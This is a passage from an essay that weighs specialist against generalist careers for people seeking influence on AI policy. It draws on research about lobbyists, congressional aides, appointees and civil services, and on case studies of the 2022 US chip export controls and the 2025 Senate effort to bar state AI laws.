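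Former White House staff brought in about 12 to 15 per cent more than equally connected lobbyists. This could reflect contacts that don't show up in the donations, knowledge of how the White House works, or the prestige of having the White House on a CV. The difference is at least consistent with the view that a government post builds career capital.

The findings on sudden booms in an issue are more discouraging for aspiring experts. When spending on an issue rose by 10 per cent, the number of lobbyists working on it rose by about 5 per cent, and most of the newcomers seem to have been non-specialists. Specialists' share of these lobbyists fell, and specialists' average revenue did not rise.

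This could mean that expertise does little to win a lobbying contest, or that lobbying firms can easily get it from academics and companies when they need it. Only the first would mean that experts lack influence. In the second case, an academic who briefs a lobbying firm for a day could provide the argument that changes a bill and never appear in the data. Officials also sometimes seek out experts directly, as they did during COVID-19. But someone who becomes an expert on AI rules hoping to be the only one available during a policy window will probably face more competition than they planned for.

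Bertrand and colleagues also tested whether expertise was worth more to lobbyists who had connections, and found no meaningful effect. Expertise and connections each seemed to add a separate premium.

### What happens when a patron leaves

People with good connections may also be more capable, which would make the connections look more valuable than they are. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) addresses this problem by studying former congressional aides who became lobbyists. When the senator an aide worked for retires or loses an election, the aide still knows as much about policy but no longer has that contact in the Senate.

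These lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. It had not declined before the senator left, but it dropped in the first half-year afterwards and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The researchers compared the lobbyists with others whose former employers belonged to the same party and chamber, so a change in which party held power does not explain the fall.

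The effect depended on how powerful the politician had been. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that former aides to senators on the Finance Committee lost 36 per cent, and former aides to senators on Appropriations lost 31 per cent. In the House, the average effect was small and statistically insignificant, but former aides to members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35 per cent. Lobbyists whose former employers sat on none of the leading money committees had no detectable loss. The estimates rest on fairly few people, since senators' departures affected only 88 of the lobbyists, and the committee figures divide that group further.

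This is the best evidence in the lobbying literature that access has value apart from knowledge, though the two are hard to separate completely. A former aide also knows how one senator thinks, which arguments work and what voters at home will tolerate. That knowledge becomes useless when the senator leaves, so the 24 per cent could also be a return on very narrow expertise.

Older surveys had reached the opposite conclusion, because lobbyists said that knowledge of policy and process mattered more than personal contacts, which they had an obvious reason to say. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results fit poorly with theories in which lobbyists supply only expertise, including the theory of legislative subsidy, since an allied legislator should accept useful free work from anyone. That seems a little strong, because a busy senator still has to decide whose work to trust, and a former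 aide has already earned that trust.

For someone choosing where to start, the committee results matter more than the average. A year working for a senator on a committee that handles AI could provide useful contacts for as long as the senator stays. Someone who spends that year with a less powerful member may learn a lot but make few contacts that anyone would pay for.

### Expertise as insurance

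Specialisation offers lobbyists some protection when a contact in Congress loses power. *Leveraging who you know by what you know* (Byun, Frake and Agarwal, 2018) studied lobbyists whose contacts gained or lost power. Lobbyists tended to lose revenue when a contact lost power, but specialists lost less than generalists. Generalists gained more revenue than specialists when a contact gained power.

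Byun and colleagues suggest that specialists lose less because clients find it harder to replace someone with deep knowledge of their subject, and because specialists have closer relationships with their clients. When a friend becomes a committee chair, a generalist can sell the new access to clients in many fields, while a specialist in farm policy can sell it only to farm clients.

This is more convincing than a simple comparison of specialists with generalists because it compares the same lobbyists before and after their contacts' power changed. It also qualifies the finding that expertise and connections simply add up, since the average may hide that each kind of lobbyist does better under different political conditions.

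Only part of the specialists' protection would carry over to AI policy. An advocate who knows export law will still know it after a friendly senator loses an election. But some of that protection came from loyal clients, and an advocate at a think tank has a donor instead, who may lose interest for different reasons.

### Why fees are a weak guide to influence

These fees measure what clients will pay, which depends on scarcity as well as importance. Suppose a company needs an amendment and has to hire both a lawyer to draft it and someone whose calls a senator returns. If there are fifty suitable lawyers and only two people with that access, most of the money will go to the person with access, even though the amendment would also fail without the lawyer.

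Clients may also pay for things that never change a policy. Some want early warning of what Congress will do, and some want to show their shareholders that they tried. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients get a return. They infer from clients' continued payments that clients expect one. Bertrand and colleagues also don't measure whether any bill changed.

Even as evidence on access, the studies cover only part of the original dispute, because everyone they compare works outside government. They show that contacts made in government are valuable to people who later lobby it, but they cannot show whether an aide who stays in a senator's office has more influence than one who leaves to become a lobbyist.

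AI advocates can also lose the benefit of a connection more easily than paid lobbyists. If a senator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who knows the senator can look for defence clients. An advocate who wants limits on frontier models has to stay with that subject, so a contact whose responsibilities change may still help with introductions but is much less useful. Advocates therefore have reason to put less weight on connections than lobbyists' fees suggest, and to value contacts who are likely to stay on the subject, such as committee staff.

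Expertise may also be scarcer among advocates than it was among lobbyists in the 2000s. A small nonprofit often can't hire a chip engineer for a week, as a large lobbying firm can, and few of the engineers who could help will share the nonprofit's aims. But access may be scarcer too, because advocates usually have no corporate clients and few donations to offer. The lobbying data don't show which shortage is worse for people working on AI.

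These reasons don't justify ignoring the studies. If clients with a lot of money at stake consistently pay more for contacts than for expertise, advocates who plan to rely on expertise alone should have a good reason to think their situation is different. One such reason would be that they have knowledge that an official can check and that no company will supply.

### Where the ideas in major laws come from

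The text of a law is closer to policy than a lobbyist's fee is, but following a single bill from its introduction to the president's desk can be misleading. In *Cracking the black box of lawmaking*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) give the example of a seven-page bill about mortgage subsidies for military personnel. By the time Congress passed it, the bill had become the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law, and was more than 900 pages long. They therefore traced individual policy ideas through the wording of many bills.

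The political scientist Jeremy Gelman used a similar method on seven landmark laws that Congress passed during different policy windows. Software compared sections of each law with earlier bills to find where each idea first appeared. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* reports that Congress put the laws together in very different ways, even laws of similar types. Many members contributed at many stages. Gelman added in Roll Call's *Where do ‘untraceable’ laws come from* (2025) that these members included some who get little credit for legislating.

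Most of the ideas were fairly new. Those that had been in Congress for a while had usually been there for only a few years, and Gelman thinks members act when they know something is about to happen. His software covers only bills, so it would date a proposal from its introduction in Congress even if the proposal had already spent a decade in think-tank reports. The finding therefore need not conflict with Kingdon's account, in which specialists may refine proposals for years before a window opens.

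The finding is mildly encouraging for outside experts, because a proposal can get into a major law without a long history in Congress or a famous first sponsor. An expert may be able to get a clause into the text if they have a good one ready, know one willing member and hear in time about a chance to add it.

About 15 per cent of sections had no match in any earlier bill going back to 1993. They appeared at the end of the process, when members negotiate in private. Gelman told Roll Call that such late additions used to come from conference committees, where members of both chambers settled their differences. Party leaders now add them, taking ideas from other members or supplying their own. An outsider who hasn't already convinced someone close to the leadership has little chance of influencing this part of a law, and may not see it until it is finished.

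Party leaders do not control everything that Congress adds late to spending packages. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Published and Forthcoming Papers* summarises research by Molly Reynolds and Peter Hanson, who studied bills attached to large spending packages and found that ordinary members could still get their proposals included, that the relevant committees could still block them, and that the process was bipartisan. An AI clause in such a package may therefore depend more on a committee aide who knows the subject than on anyone in the leadership. The same list includes work on congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You. They argue that partisanship and close competition for power affect whom members seek information from, which gives leaders and interest groups chances to control what Congress hears.

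Gelman's figure of 15 per cent does not show how much of a law insiders wrote. Insiders may also have written much of the other 85 per cent, since a bill names its sponsor but not the person who drafted it. Some of the late additions may have started with an outside expert who knew the right person to call. Gelman says that finding out requires asking who wrote each section.

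## How specialists and generalists perform once in office

Researchers can rarely find out who wrote each clause of a law, but public records show which bills legislators sponsor, where aides work and how long officials stay in a job. Several studies have used such records to compare people who already hold government posts, which was not possible with the data on lobbyists' fees. None of the studies is about AI, and each measures breadth or experience differently.

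### Legislators

Members of Congress vote on bills in every area, but they choose which bills to introduce. Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Foxes vs. Hedgehogs*, used those choices to measure how far each member specialised between 1973 and 2016. They sorted bills into 19 issue areas, such as agriculture and transport, and calculated the share of each member's bills that fell into the area where that member introduced the most. The average was 34 per cent in the House and 27 per cent in the Senate.

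Volden and Wiseman compared this share with the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score. The score depends on how many bills the member sponsors in a two-year Congress, how far each bill gets towards becoming law, and whether it is commemorative, substantive, or both substantive and significant. The average score in each chamber is 1. They left out the tenth of members who sponsored the most bills and the tenth who sponsored the fewest. That left 7,511 observations from the House and 1,737 from the Senate, each covering one member in one Congress. They controlled for seniority, party and leadership positions, among other things.

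Legislators who specialised tended to be more effective, but only up to a point. Predicted effectiveness was highest for representatives who put 58 per cent of their bills into one area and for senators who put 49 per cent. About 90 per cent of members spread their bills more widely than that.

The gains are modest for a typical member. The estimates imply that a representative who moved from the average share of bills in their largest area to the best share would gain about 0.12 points. Compared with a member at the best share, one who put every bill into one area would lose about 0.35 points, and one who put only a tenth of their bills into their largest area would lose nearly 0.5. When Volden and Wiseman compared members only with themselves in other years, the gain from the average to the best share fell to about 0.07 points.

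Chairing a House committee, by contrast, is associated with about 2.5 extra points. Some of that only reflects chairs sponsoring bills on behalf of their committee or party. Even so, a legislator's position seems to matter far more than their mix of subjects. Position also affects how much specialising helps. The best share is 71 per cent for subcommittee chairs and 43 per cent for chairs of full committees, which cover more subjects.

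A specialist's effectiveness also depends on whether Congress is interested in the subject. Volden and Wiseman give the example of Kika de la Garza, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee. He was highly effective every five years or so, when the farm bill needed renewing, and much less effective once Congress had turned to other subjects. AI specialists have no comparable bill that needs regular renewal, though the annual defence bill sometimes serves the same purpose.

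Specialists, members of Congress who put at least half of their bills into one policy area, became more common from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s and have generally become rarer since. In the early 1970s, about half of House members had no area that took up a quarter of their bills. Volden and Wiseman's *Members of Congress are Specializing Less Often* puts specialists at about 20 per cent of the House and 5 to 10 per cent of the Senate. The share of a member's bills in one area that is associated with the highest effectiveness has also fallen. Volden and Wiseman suggest that committees lost power to party leaders, which would give members less reason to master a subject.

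The study's main weakness is that a share of bills measures attention, not knowledge. As in the lobbying data, the subject areas are far broader than one set of rules. The effectiveness score ignores amendments, blocked bills and text that ends up in another legislator's bill, so it would miss much of what an expert on one clause might achieve.

Some lawmaking skill doesn't depend on knowledge of a particular subject. Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?*, scored legislators in 46 states and found that the highly effective ones from more professional legislatures did better in Congress than other members. But members who came from part-time legislatures with few staff did worse than members with no state experience, according to Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership*, which attributes this to habits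 they could not break. This supports the view that knowing how government works is a skill, but it seems to transfer best between institutions that work in similar ways.

### Congressional aides

Few advocates will become legislators, so the research on aides is more relevant to the original dispute. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) examines the personal staff of House members, mostly between 1997 and 2013. It adds up the years that each office's legislative aides had worked in Congress and compares the total with the member's effectiveness score.

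For the average member, aides' combined years of experience made no clear difference to the member's legislative effectiveness score. But committee chairs scored a full point higher when their aides had about seven and a half more years of experience in total. Crosson and colleagues equate a point with getting one more major bill into law. New members also benefited, scoring about 11 per cent higher with five more years of staff experience.

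The longest-serving aide's experience mattered more than the total. Members whose longest-serving aide had five more years in Congress scored about 17 per cent higher, and committee chairs scored 36 per cent higher. Members who hired more legislative aides or spent more on them did no better. One aide with a decade's experience therefore seems to be worth more than several newcomers, but fewer than a quarter of representatives employed an aide with that much experience in 2013–14.

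Most of these results compare a member's score in one Congress with the same member's score in others, so a lasting interest in lawmaking can't explain them. But a member who became more ambitious might have both scored higher and kept a veteran aide as a result. The result for new members is weaker because it compares different people, and those who hire veterans may be more capable to begin with.

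Crosson and colleagues also counted an aide's years in Congress regardless of subject. An aide who had spent ten years on health would look the same as one who had spent them on a dozen subjects. If anything, this is evidence for the value of experience in the institution, which generalists also gain if they stay.

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, estimated how much of a House office's output comes from its aides rather than the member. They followed about 15,000 aides through payroll records from 2016 to 2022 and used the roughly 2,800 who changed offices to separate the two. If an office produces more bills after an aide arrives and the aide's old office produces fewer, the aide was probably responsible for part of the change. By this method, staff account for at least 40 per cent of the gap in bills between the more and less productive halves of the House. Their share falls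 to between 20 and 25 per cent for bills that get out of committee or pass the House, stages at which committee staff and party leaders have more say.

That is a large share for people whose names don't appear on the bills, but it is for a whole office, which can have up to 18 full-time staff. Kao and Ji also credit aides with the effects of anything that follows them from job to job, such as a lobbyist who brings draft bills to a trusted aide wherever the aide works. A count of bills doesn't show whether an aide got the member to introduce something the member would otherwise have ignored.

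Their work on ideology comes closer to that question. They found that a bill's place on the left–right scale depended mostly on the member, but that staff accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between offices on less partisan issues. This fits Kalil's experience that aides have the most freedom where their superiors have no firm opinion. An aide working on AI would therefore have more freedom on technical questions where the parties haven't yet taken sides.

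Kao and Ji also found that aides contributed less to legislation after becoming chief of staff. A count of bills leaves out much of a chief of staff's work, including deciding what the member spends time on. Still, an advocate who is good at drafting AI bills might want to think carefully before accepting that promotion.

The average aide stays in Congress for just over two years and holds each job title for 1.3 years. Most aides therefore leave long before they could become veterans like those in Crosson and colleagues' results. Aides whose bosses may lose the next election are also less likely to apply for training, according to the Batten School's *Improving Expertise of Congressional Staff*, so a newcomer who wants to learn may do better working for a member in a safe seat.

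### Political appointees and career managers

In the executive branch, the closest comparison is between political appointees, who have more often worked in several departments, and career officials, who have usually risen within one. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) compared 614 federal programmes run by 245 heads of bureaus, the units that make up a department, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the George W. Bush administration gave each programme. Agencies and White House budget examiners answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, and results made up half of the score.

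Programmes under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than those under career managers, after Lewis allowed for each programme's type, size and political origins. Near the bottom of the ranking, that gap, which isn't huge, would move a programme from the 5th percentile to the 10th.

Lewis then looked at which parts of a manager's background went with better scores:

| Manager's background | Total score | Score for purpose and design |
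|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 4 to 6 points higher | No clear difference |
| Ten more months in the job | About 2 points higher | No clear difference |
| Had worked in another federal department | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Had managed in business or a nonprofit | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Had worked in Congress | No clear difference | About 13 points higher |
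| Had worked in the White House | No clear difference | About 14 points higher |

The benefit of staying in the job levelled off only after seven to ten years. Career managers had held their jobs for 38 months on average, compared with 20 months for Senate-confirmed appointees.

The last column matters most to an advocate because it covers whether a programme has a clear purpose and a sensible design. Experience in Congress or the White House seems to help with purpose and design, while experience in the bureau helps with running the programme afterwards. The better background therefore depends partly on whether someone wants to shape a new AI policy or make an existing one work. However, the gains in purpose and design look larger than they would be in practice, because about half of the programmes already had full marks for them.

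Lewis gives other possible reasons why work in another department didn't help. Governments may send experienced generalists to the hardest programmes, or move people around because they failed elsewhere. His results on managers' backgrounds are also smaller and less certain when he compares programmes within the same department.

The study's main weakness is its scores, because an administration was rating its own programmes. Programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which looks like bias. Lewis argues that any bias would probably have favoured the president's own appointees, so the real gap could be wider.

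A later study of 1,016 programmes by Nick Gallo and Lewis found that appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than both other appointees and career managers, according to The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013). Kalil entered government through a campaign, but he coordinated policy rather than running a bureau. Someone who expects to run an AI testing programme has more reason to worry about this finding than someone who wants to advise on what to test.

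### Careers in the Indian Administrative Service

In *Specialization and Career Dynamics*, Ferguson and Hasan (2013) studied the postings from 1974 to 2008 of India's elite administrators, who hold many of the most senior posts in central and state government. Officers who specialised were more likely to be promoted at every stage of their careers.

To find out why, Ferguson and Hasan checked whether officers' new jobs used the skills they had built up. Early in a career, this made little difference. An officer who had specialised in agriculture could be promoted to a job unrelated to farming, which suggests that superiors took specialising as a sign of general ability. Later in their careers, officers benefited from the skills themselves.

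Promotion may give an officer more power to change policy, but the study doesn't show that specialists used that power well, or at all. Superiors may also have given the most promising officers a run of related jobs, in which case ability would explain both the specialising and the promotions. The data come from official record sheets, one per officer. Ferguson and Hasan had to use some judgement in classifying the officers' experience, and Ferguson says in *Replication materials for Ferguson & Hasan 2013* that their choices can affect the results.

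The finding is still useful to someone who worries that learning one subject will end their career in general government, because specialising helped officers' careers even in this service, which has a strong generalist tradition. It also raises a question about the timing of a reform that an Indian government commission proposed in 2008. The reform would have assigned officers to one of 12 fields after 13 years' service, so that they had three or four years in a field before reaching senior management. Sharma, Unnikrishnan and Sharma (2022), in *Debates on Administrative Reform in India*, note that other official reports also recommended that specialisation start before the top jobs. Ferguson and Hasan's results suggest that officers have reason to start well before the 13th year.

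### The British argument about generalists

The Indian service inherited its generalism from its colonial predecessor, and the British civil service grew from similar ideas. Two reports in 1854, one on the colonial service in India and one on the British civil service, recommended choosing officials by competitive examination. The report on India praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge who had studied nothing related to their future work.

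More than a century later, the Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968) attacked the result. It said the civil service's ideal administrator was a "gifted layman" who changed jobs often and relied on knowing how government worked. The committee thought this ideal was obsolete at every level. Key officials rarely stayed in a job for longer than two or three years, and they often moved to a very different area.

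It also objected that many scientists and engineers worked in a separate hierarchy, while generalists kept control of policy and money. A member of the consultancy group that advised the committee recalled in the New Statesman that people summed this up as "the expert on tap, but not on top". The writer also said the service moved officials every two years because it believed knowing too much would cloud their judgement.

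The Fulton Committee criticised specialists as well as generalists. It thought many specialists could practise only their own skill, and wanted Britain to train people like the French *polytechniciens*, who were both engineers and administrators. It also praised the civil service's ability to improvise, which had let it set up new departments quickly. This is one of the better arguments for having officials who can work in any department, and it applies to AI because governments have recently had to set up AI units in a hurry.

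Many people thought the attack went too far. Lord Simey, a member of the committee, dissented from its opening chapter. An editorial in The Spectator (1968) called the charges "grossly exaggerated". In the same issue, a former member of the service found it hard to believe that an institution so widely admired had become obsolete so quickly. The chapter had "come in for heavy fire" inside and outside the service by the time the House of Commons debated it that November, according to Hansard (1968).

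The generalist survived, and in 2005 the government was again reforming civil servants' skills. Public Finance's *Whitehall opens door to specialist generalists* (2005) began by declaring the generalist dead and wishing the generalist long life. Grama and Thomas were joining a long-running argument when, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, they welcomed the end of the generalist idea. Generalists may have lasted because ministers keep finding them useful, or because officials still have to change jobs to get ahead.

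The skills Grama and Thomas have in mind are knowing how Parliament works, understanding what a minister needs and getting a decision through a complicated institution. They do not want to replace generalists with scientists. They cite Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, who described Singapore's senior administrators as specialists in the business of government. Treating these skills as a profession would mean teaching them deliberately. Outsiders can now see them as a "dark art" that people learn only on the job, which makes it harder for people from less privileged backgrounds to get in.

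They argue that officials also need to know their subject, because most policy areas have become too complex to learn casually. One of their reasons is that an official who uses a language model to prepare advice needs enough knowledge to notice when the model is wrong.

Frequent moves make that knowledge hard to build. Turnover in the British policy profession is highest at senior levels, and officials who keep leaving lose their grasp of the subject and their relationships with outside experts. Singapore has lengthened the postings of its top officials, and Maniam reported that the people they deal with loved the change. This evidence comes mostly from a panel discussion, so it is much weaker than a comparison of results, but it is consistent with Lewis's finding on time in the job.

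Fulton's critique combined complaints about breadth and short stays, but the two don't always go together. A generalist can cover all of technology policy for eight years, while a specialist can leave too soon, after 18 months on one narrow rule. Lewis's results are clearer evidence against short stays than against breadth.

### The case for moving between posts

People who defend moving between posts have some good arguments. Patrick Vallance, the science minister and a speaker on the same panel, thought moving around a bit lets officials do different things and see what other work exists. Maniam added that it makes them less inclined to defend their own department's turf. That would help with AI policy, which often crosses departments.

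India's Seventh Central Pay Commission, which reported in 2015, wanted senior administrators to know their field. According to Sharma and colleagues, commission member Vivek Rae replied that a career across many fields was itself an essential specialisation, and that managerial skill mattered more than subject knowledge at the level where officials make policy.

Lewis found that work in other departments didn't help officials run programmes, which gives Rae little support. The results on designing programmes give him more support, though the experience that helped there was in Congress and the White House. A career of the kind Rae describes could include similar political work, but whether it teaches the same things probably depends on how close the official gets to ministers.

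Moving between subjects also limits the damage when one goes out of favour, as agriculture did for de la Garza between farm bills. An official who has regulated the same few AI companies for ten years may start to see problems as those companies do. A newcomer would be less likely to do so, but easier to mislead.

### What this means for an AI official

The studies give an official joining an AI team a reason to stay longer than usual. Someone who leaves after 18 months will probably have seen the team announce a policy but not learned whether companies complied. An official who wants variety may do better to move between AI subjects, such as chip exports, model testing and government purchasing, than to move to pensions. That would resemble the mix that works best for legislators, though it is a guess that the same applies to civil servants.

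An advocate in Congress might look for a member who already introduces many technology bills, then try to become that member's longest-serving aide. Someone who wants to design new programmes in an agency may benefit more from first spending a few years in Congress or the White House than from spending them in another agency. Officials may not have full control over whether they stay, particularly in the United States, where recent changes have weakened job protection for some career posts.

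Lewis's findings are hardest to apply to the newest AI bodies, because an institute that opened in 2023 cannot have staff with ten years' experience there. Older offices have many experienced staff, but their experience is mostly in other subjects. An official who spent years checking machine tool exports knows how the Bureau of Industry and Security works, which may well help with chip exports but may help much less with deciding whether an AI model is dangerous.

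It is also unclear how much staying in a job improves performance, because people who are good at a job tend to remain in it, while those who are bad at it may leave or be forced out. A newcomer who decided to stay for seven years because of these studies might therefore gain less than the averages suggest.

The people who did well in these studies were effective at what their employers wanted. A veteran aide helps a member pass more of the member's bills, and an experienced manager runs a programme closer to the standards the White House uses to score it. An advocate whose employer wants to speed up AI development and drop safety testing could therefore make policy worse by becoming better at the job.

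## Who shaped four AI policy decisions

A score for bills or programmes cannot show how one person's knowledge got into one rule, so this section covers four recent decisions in more detail: the American chip export controls of October 2022, the attempt in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, California's law on frontier models, and the White House's AI Action Plan. The questions for each are who wrote the text, what they knew, what posts they held, and what would probably have happened without them, though the answer to the last is always partly a guess.

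### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two entries to the list of controlled goods, one for chips above a certain performance level and one for computers containing them, and made refusal the default for most licence applications. It also used the "foreign direct product rule", which extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A Chinese company could therefore no longer design an advanced AI chip and have it made in Taiwan.

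Much of the research behind the controls came from two bodies outside the executive branch: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank then led by Jason Matheny, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, quotes an analyst who considered them the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

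The work at CSET was narrow in the sense used in the 2023 forum post. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) examined the supply chain and found that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China made about 2 per cent. They recommended that the three countries refuse to sell China the lithography machines needed for transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller, along with other equipment. They estimated that this would reduce China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when weighted by how advanced the chips were.

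But Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, because a ban would send customers to Chinese factories. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise recommended only targeted controls on chips. The 2022 rule went much further on chips, since most Chinese buyers could expect a refusal whatever the intended use, but it was narrower on equipment. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the head of the bureau put the limit for ordinary processors at 14 nanometres and said that China could keep making chips of 28 nanometres and above. So the government did not simply adopt what the think tank had published, although some of the same people worked on both.

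By 2021, several of the researchers had taken White House jobs, including Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra from CSET, Matheny himself, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. Khan comes closest to the kind of expert the 2023 post recommended. According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory where he taught, he had a master's degree in physics and a law degree and had been an intellectual property lawyer at Hewlett-Packard. While at CSET, he argued in remarks the think tank quoted that policymakers need a deep understanding of both export regulations and the technology. He used his knowledge as a director at the National Security Council, rather than from outside government or in a job at the Bureau of Industry and Security. IFP, the think tank he later joined, says he went on to advise the Commerce Secretary on AI.

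Buchanan gives the fullest account by a participant in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He says that he and his colleagues had worked out the theory by 2019 and 2020, but that getting the government to act was hard. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had the theory but everyone else was there to do the practice. The skill he most lacked in 2021 was knowing how the government makes decisions, including whom to call, how to run a meeting and how to build a coalition of agencies. He thinks he was promoted because he could explain AI to people who had the whole world to manage, though plenty of people at AI companies knew more about it. Yet he nearly always answers "Get closer to the tech" when students ask him what to learn.

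He names Chhabra as the model of someone with the skills he lacked. Several former officials told The Wire China Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said Chhabra's team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Chhabra had co-written some of CSET's reports on chips, but his job was broad. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* gives his title as coordinator for technology and national security.

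The public record contains less about the officials who put the policy into legal form. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, signed the rule. It lists Eileen Albanese, who ran one of the bureau's offices, as the contact for questions about licences. The rule has at least 18 numbered sets of changes to the regulations, which took effect on three dates. Career staff presumably drafted most of them. Estevez had spent some 36 years in defence jobs. Three weeks after the rule came out, he told an audience, "I'm not an export control lawyer." He said the Commerce Secretary had chosen him partly because he viewed trade in terms of national security.

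Somebody involved did know the procedure well. One way to control new technologies, under section 1758 of a 2018 law, requires the bureau to ask for public comment first. The bureau wrote that the matter was too urgent for this and issued an interim final rule instead. The public had until December to comment, but the controls were already in force. Nvidia, which made the best AI chips, therefore had no formal chance to fight the text beforehand.

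The team also inherited tools from the first Trump administration, which had cut off the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. Suppliers avoided the restriction by shipping from factories outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. McGuire told The Wire China that researchers had found a chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown that the government had the regulatory means to use it.

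Estevez has since described the policy as a "continuity of action" between the two administrations, in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Biden's advisers had also told the newcomers to start on equipment controls during the transition, before they could persuade anyone from inside. Some tightening of chipmaking equipment sales would therefore probably have happened without the newcomers.

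The limit on AI chips is a stronger case for their influence. It rested on the belief that computing power would determine who led in AI. Buchanan says his group held that belief in 2021 but could not prove it. ChatGPT appeared the month after the rule. Without this group, a similar limit might well have come a year or more later, after senior officials had noticed AI for themselves and Chinese companies had stocked up on Nvidia's new H100. Buchanan is crediting himself and his friends, and he and Chhabra have since worked with the AI company Anthropic, Buchanan as an adviser. But the former Commerce official had less reason to flatter the White House.

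They also depended on Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who according to Buchanan gave them "a lot of rope" at a time when few people cared about AI. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. It also helped that China held large military exercises around Taiwan in August, after a visit by the Speaker of the House. A former official said that steps already under way then became more urgent.

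Even these experts got some of the technical detail wrong. Buchanan says that in 2022 they should have measured performance relative to a chip's size, as the government did a year later. By then Nvidia had redesigned its chips for China to fall just under the 2022 limit. Before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia keep selling something close to the redesigned chip. The White House and three other agencies overruled Commerce, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China.

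The legal structure has lasted better than the policy. In August 2025, after Nvidia's chief executive appealed to him directly, President Trump let the company resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. His administration had by then closed the National Security Council directorate that designed the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who handled export policy and licences. Speaking to The Wire China, a former official compared the situation to trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists.

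That December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which Estevez considers several times better than any chip his rules would have allowed. The bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's new head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) reported that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. A licensing officer in that position has detailed knowledge and a government post but can do little against a superior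 who wants the licence granted.

In November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules on chips for overseas data centres. The new rules cover countries under American arms embargoes and five others, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. But that week the Treasury Secretary said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. The people who wrote the 2022 rule made China's purchases depend on an American official's permission, but they could not control what later officials would permit.

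### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The ban would have blocked or weakened many of the state laws that advocates had won. To survive in the Senate, it had to satisfy procedural rules as well as win a vote.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority through reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate. To keep senators from using reconciliation for everything, the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. It then drops out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to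 keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, hears arguments from both parties' staff beforehand and advises on which provisions comply. Senators nearly always follow that advice.

A plain ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the budget, and several senators worried that the House version would fail, as the law firm Mintz (2025) explained. On 5 June Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a rewritten version, and Reason magazine printed its key phrases. It offered states a share of $500 million in new funding for AI infrastructure, through an existing broadband grant programme, and let the Commerce Secretary withhold the money from states that regulated AI models. This made the ban a condition on federal spending, which a budget bill may contain.

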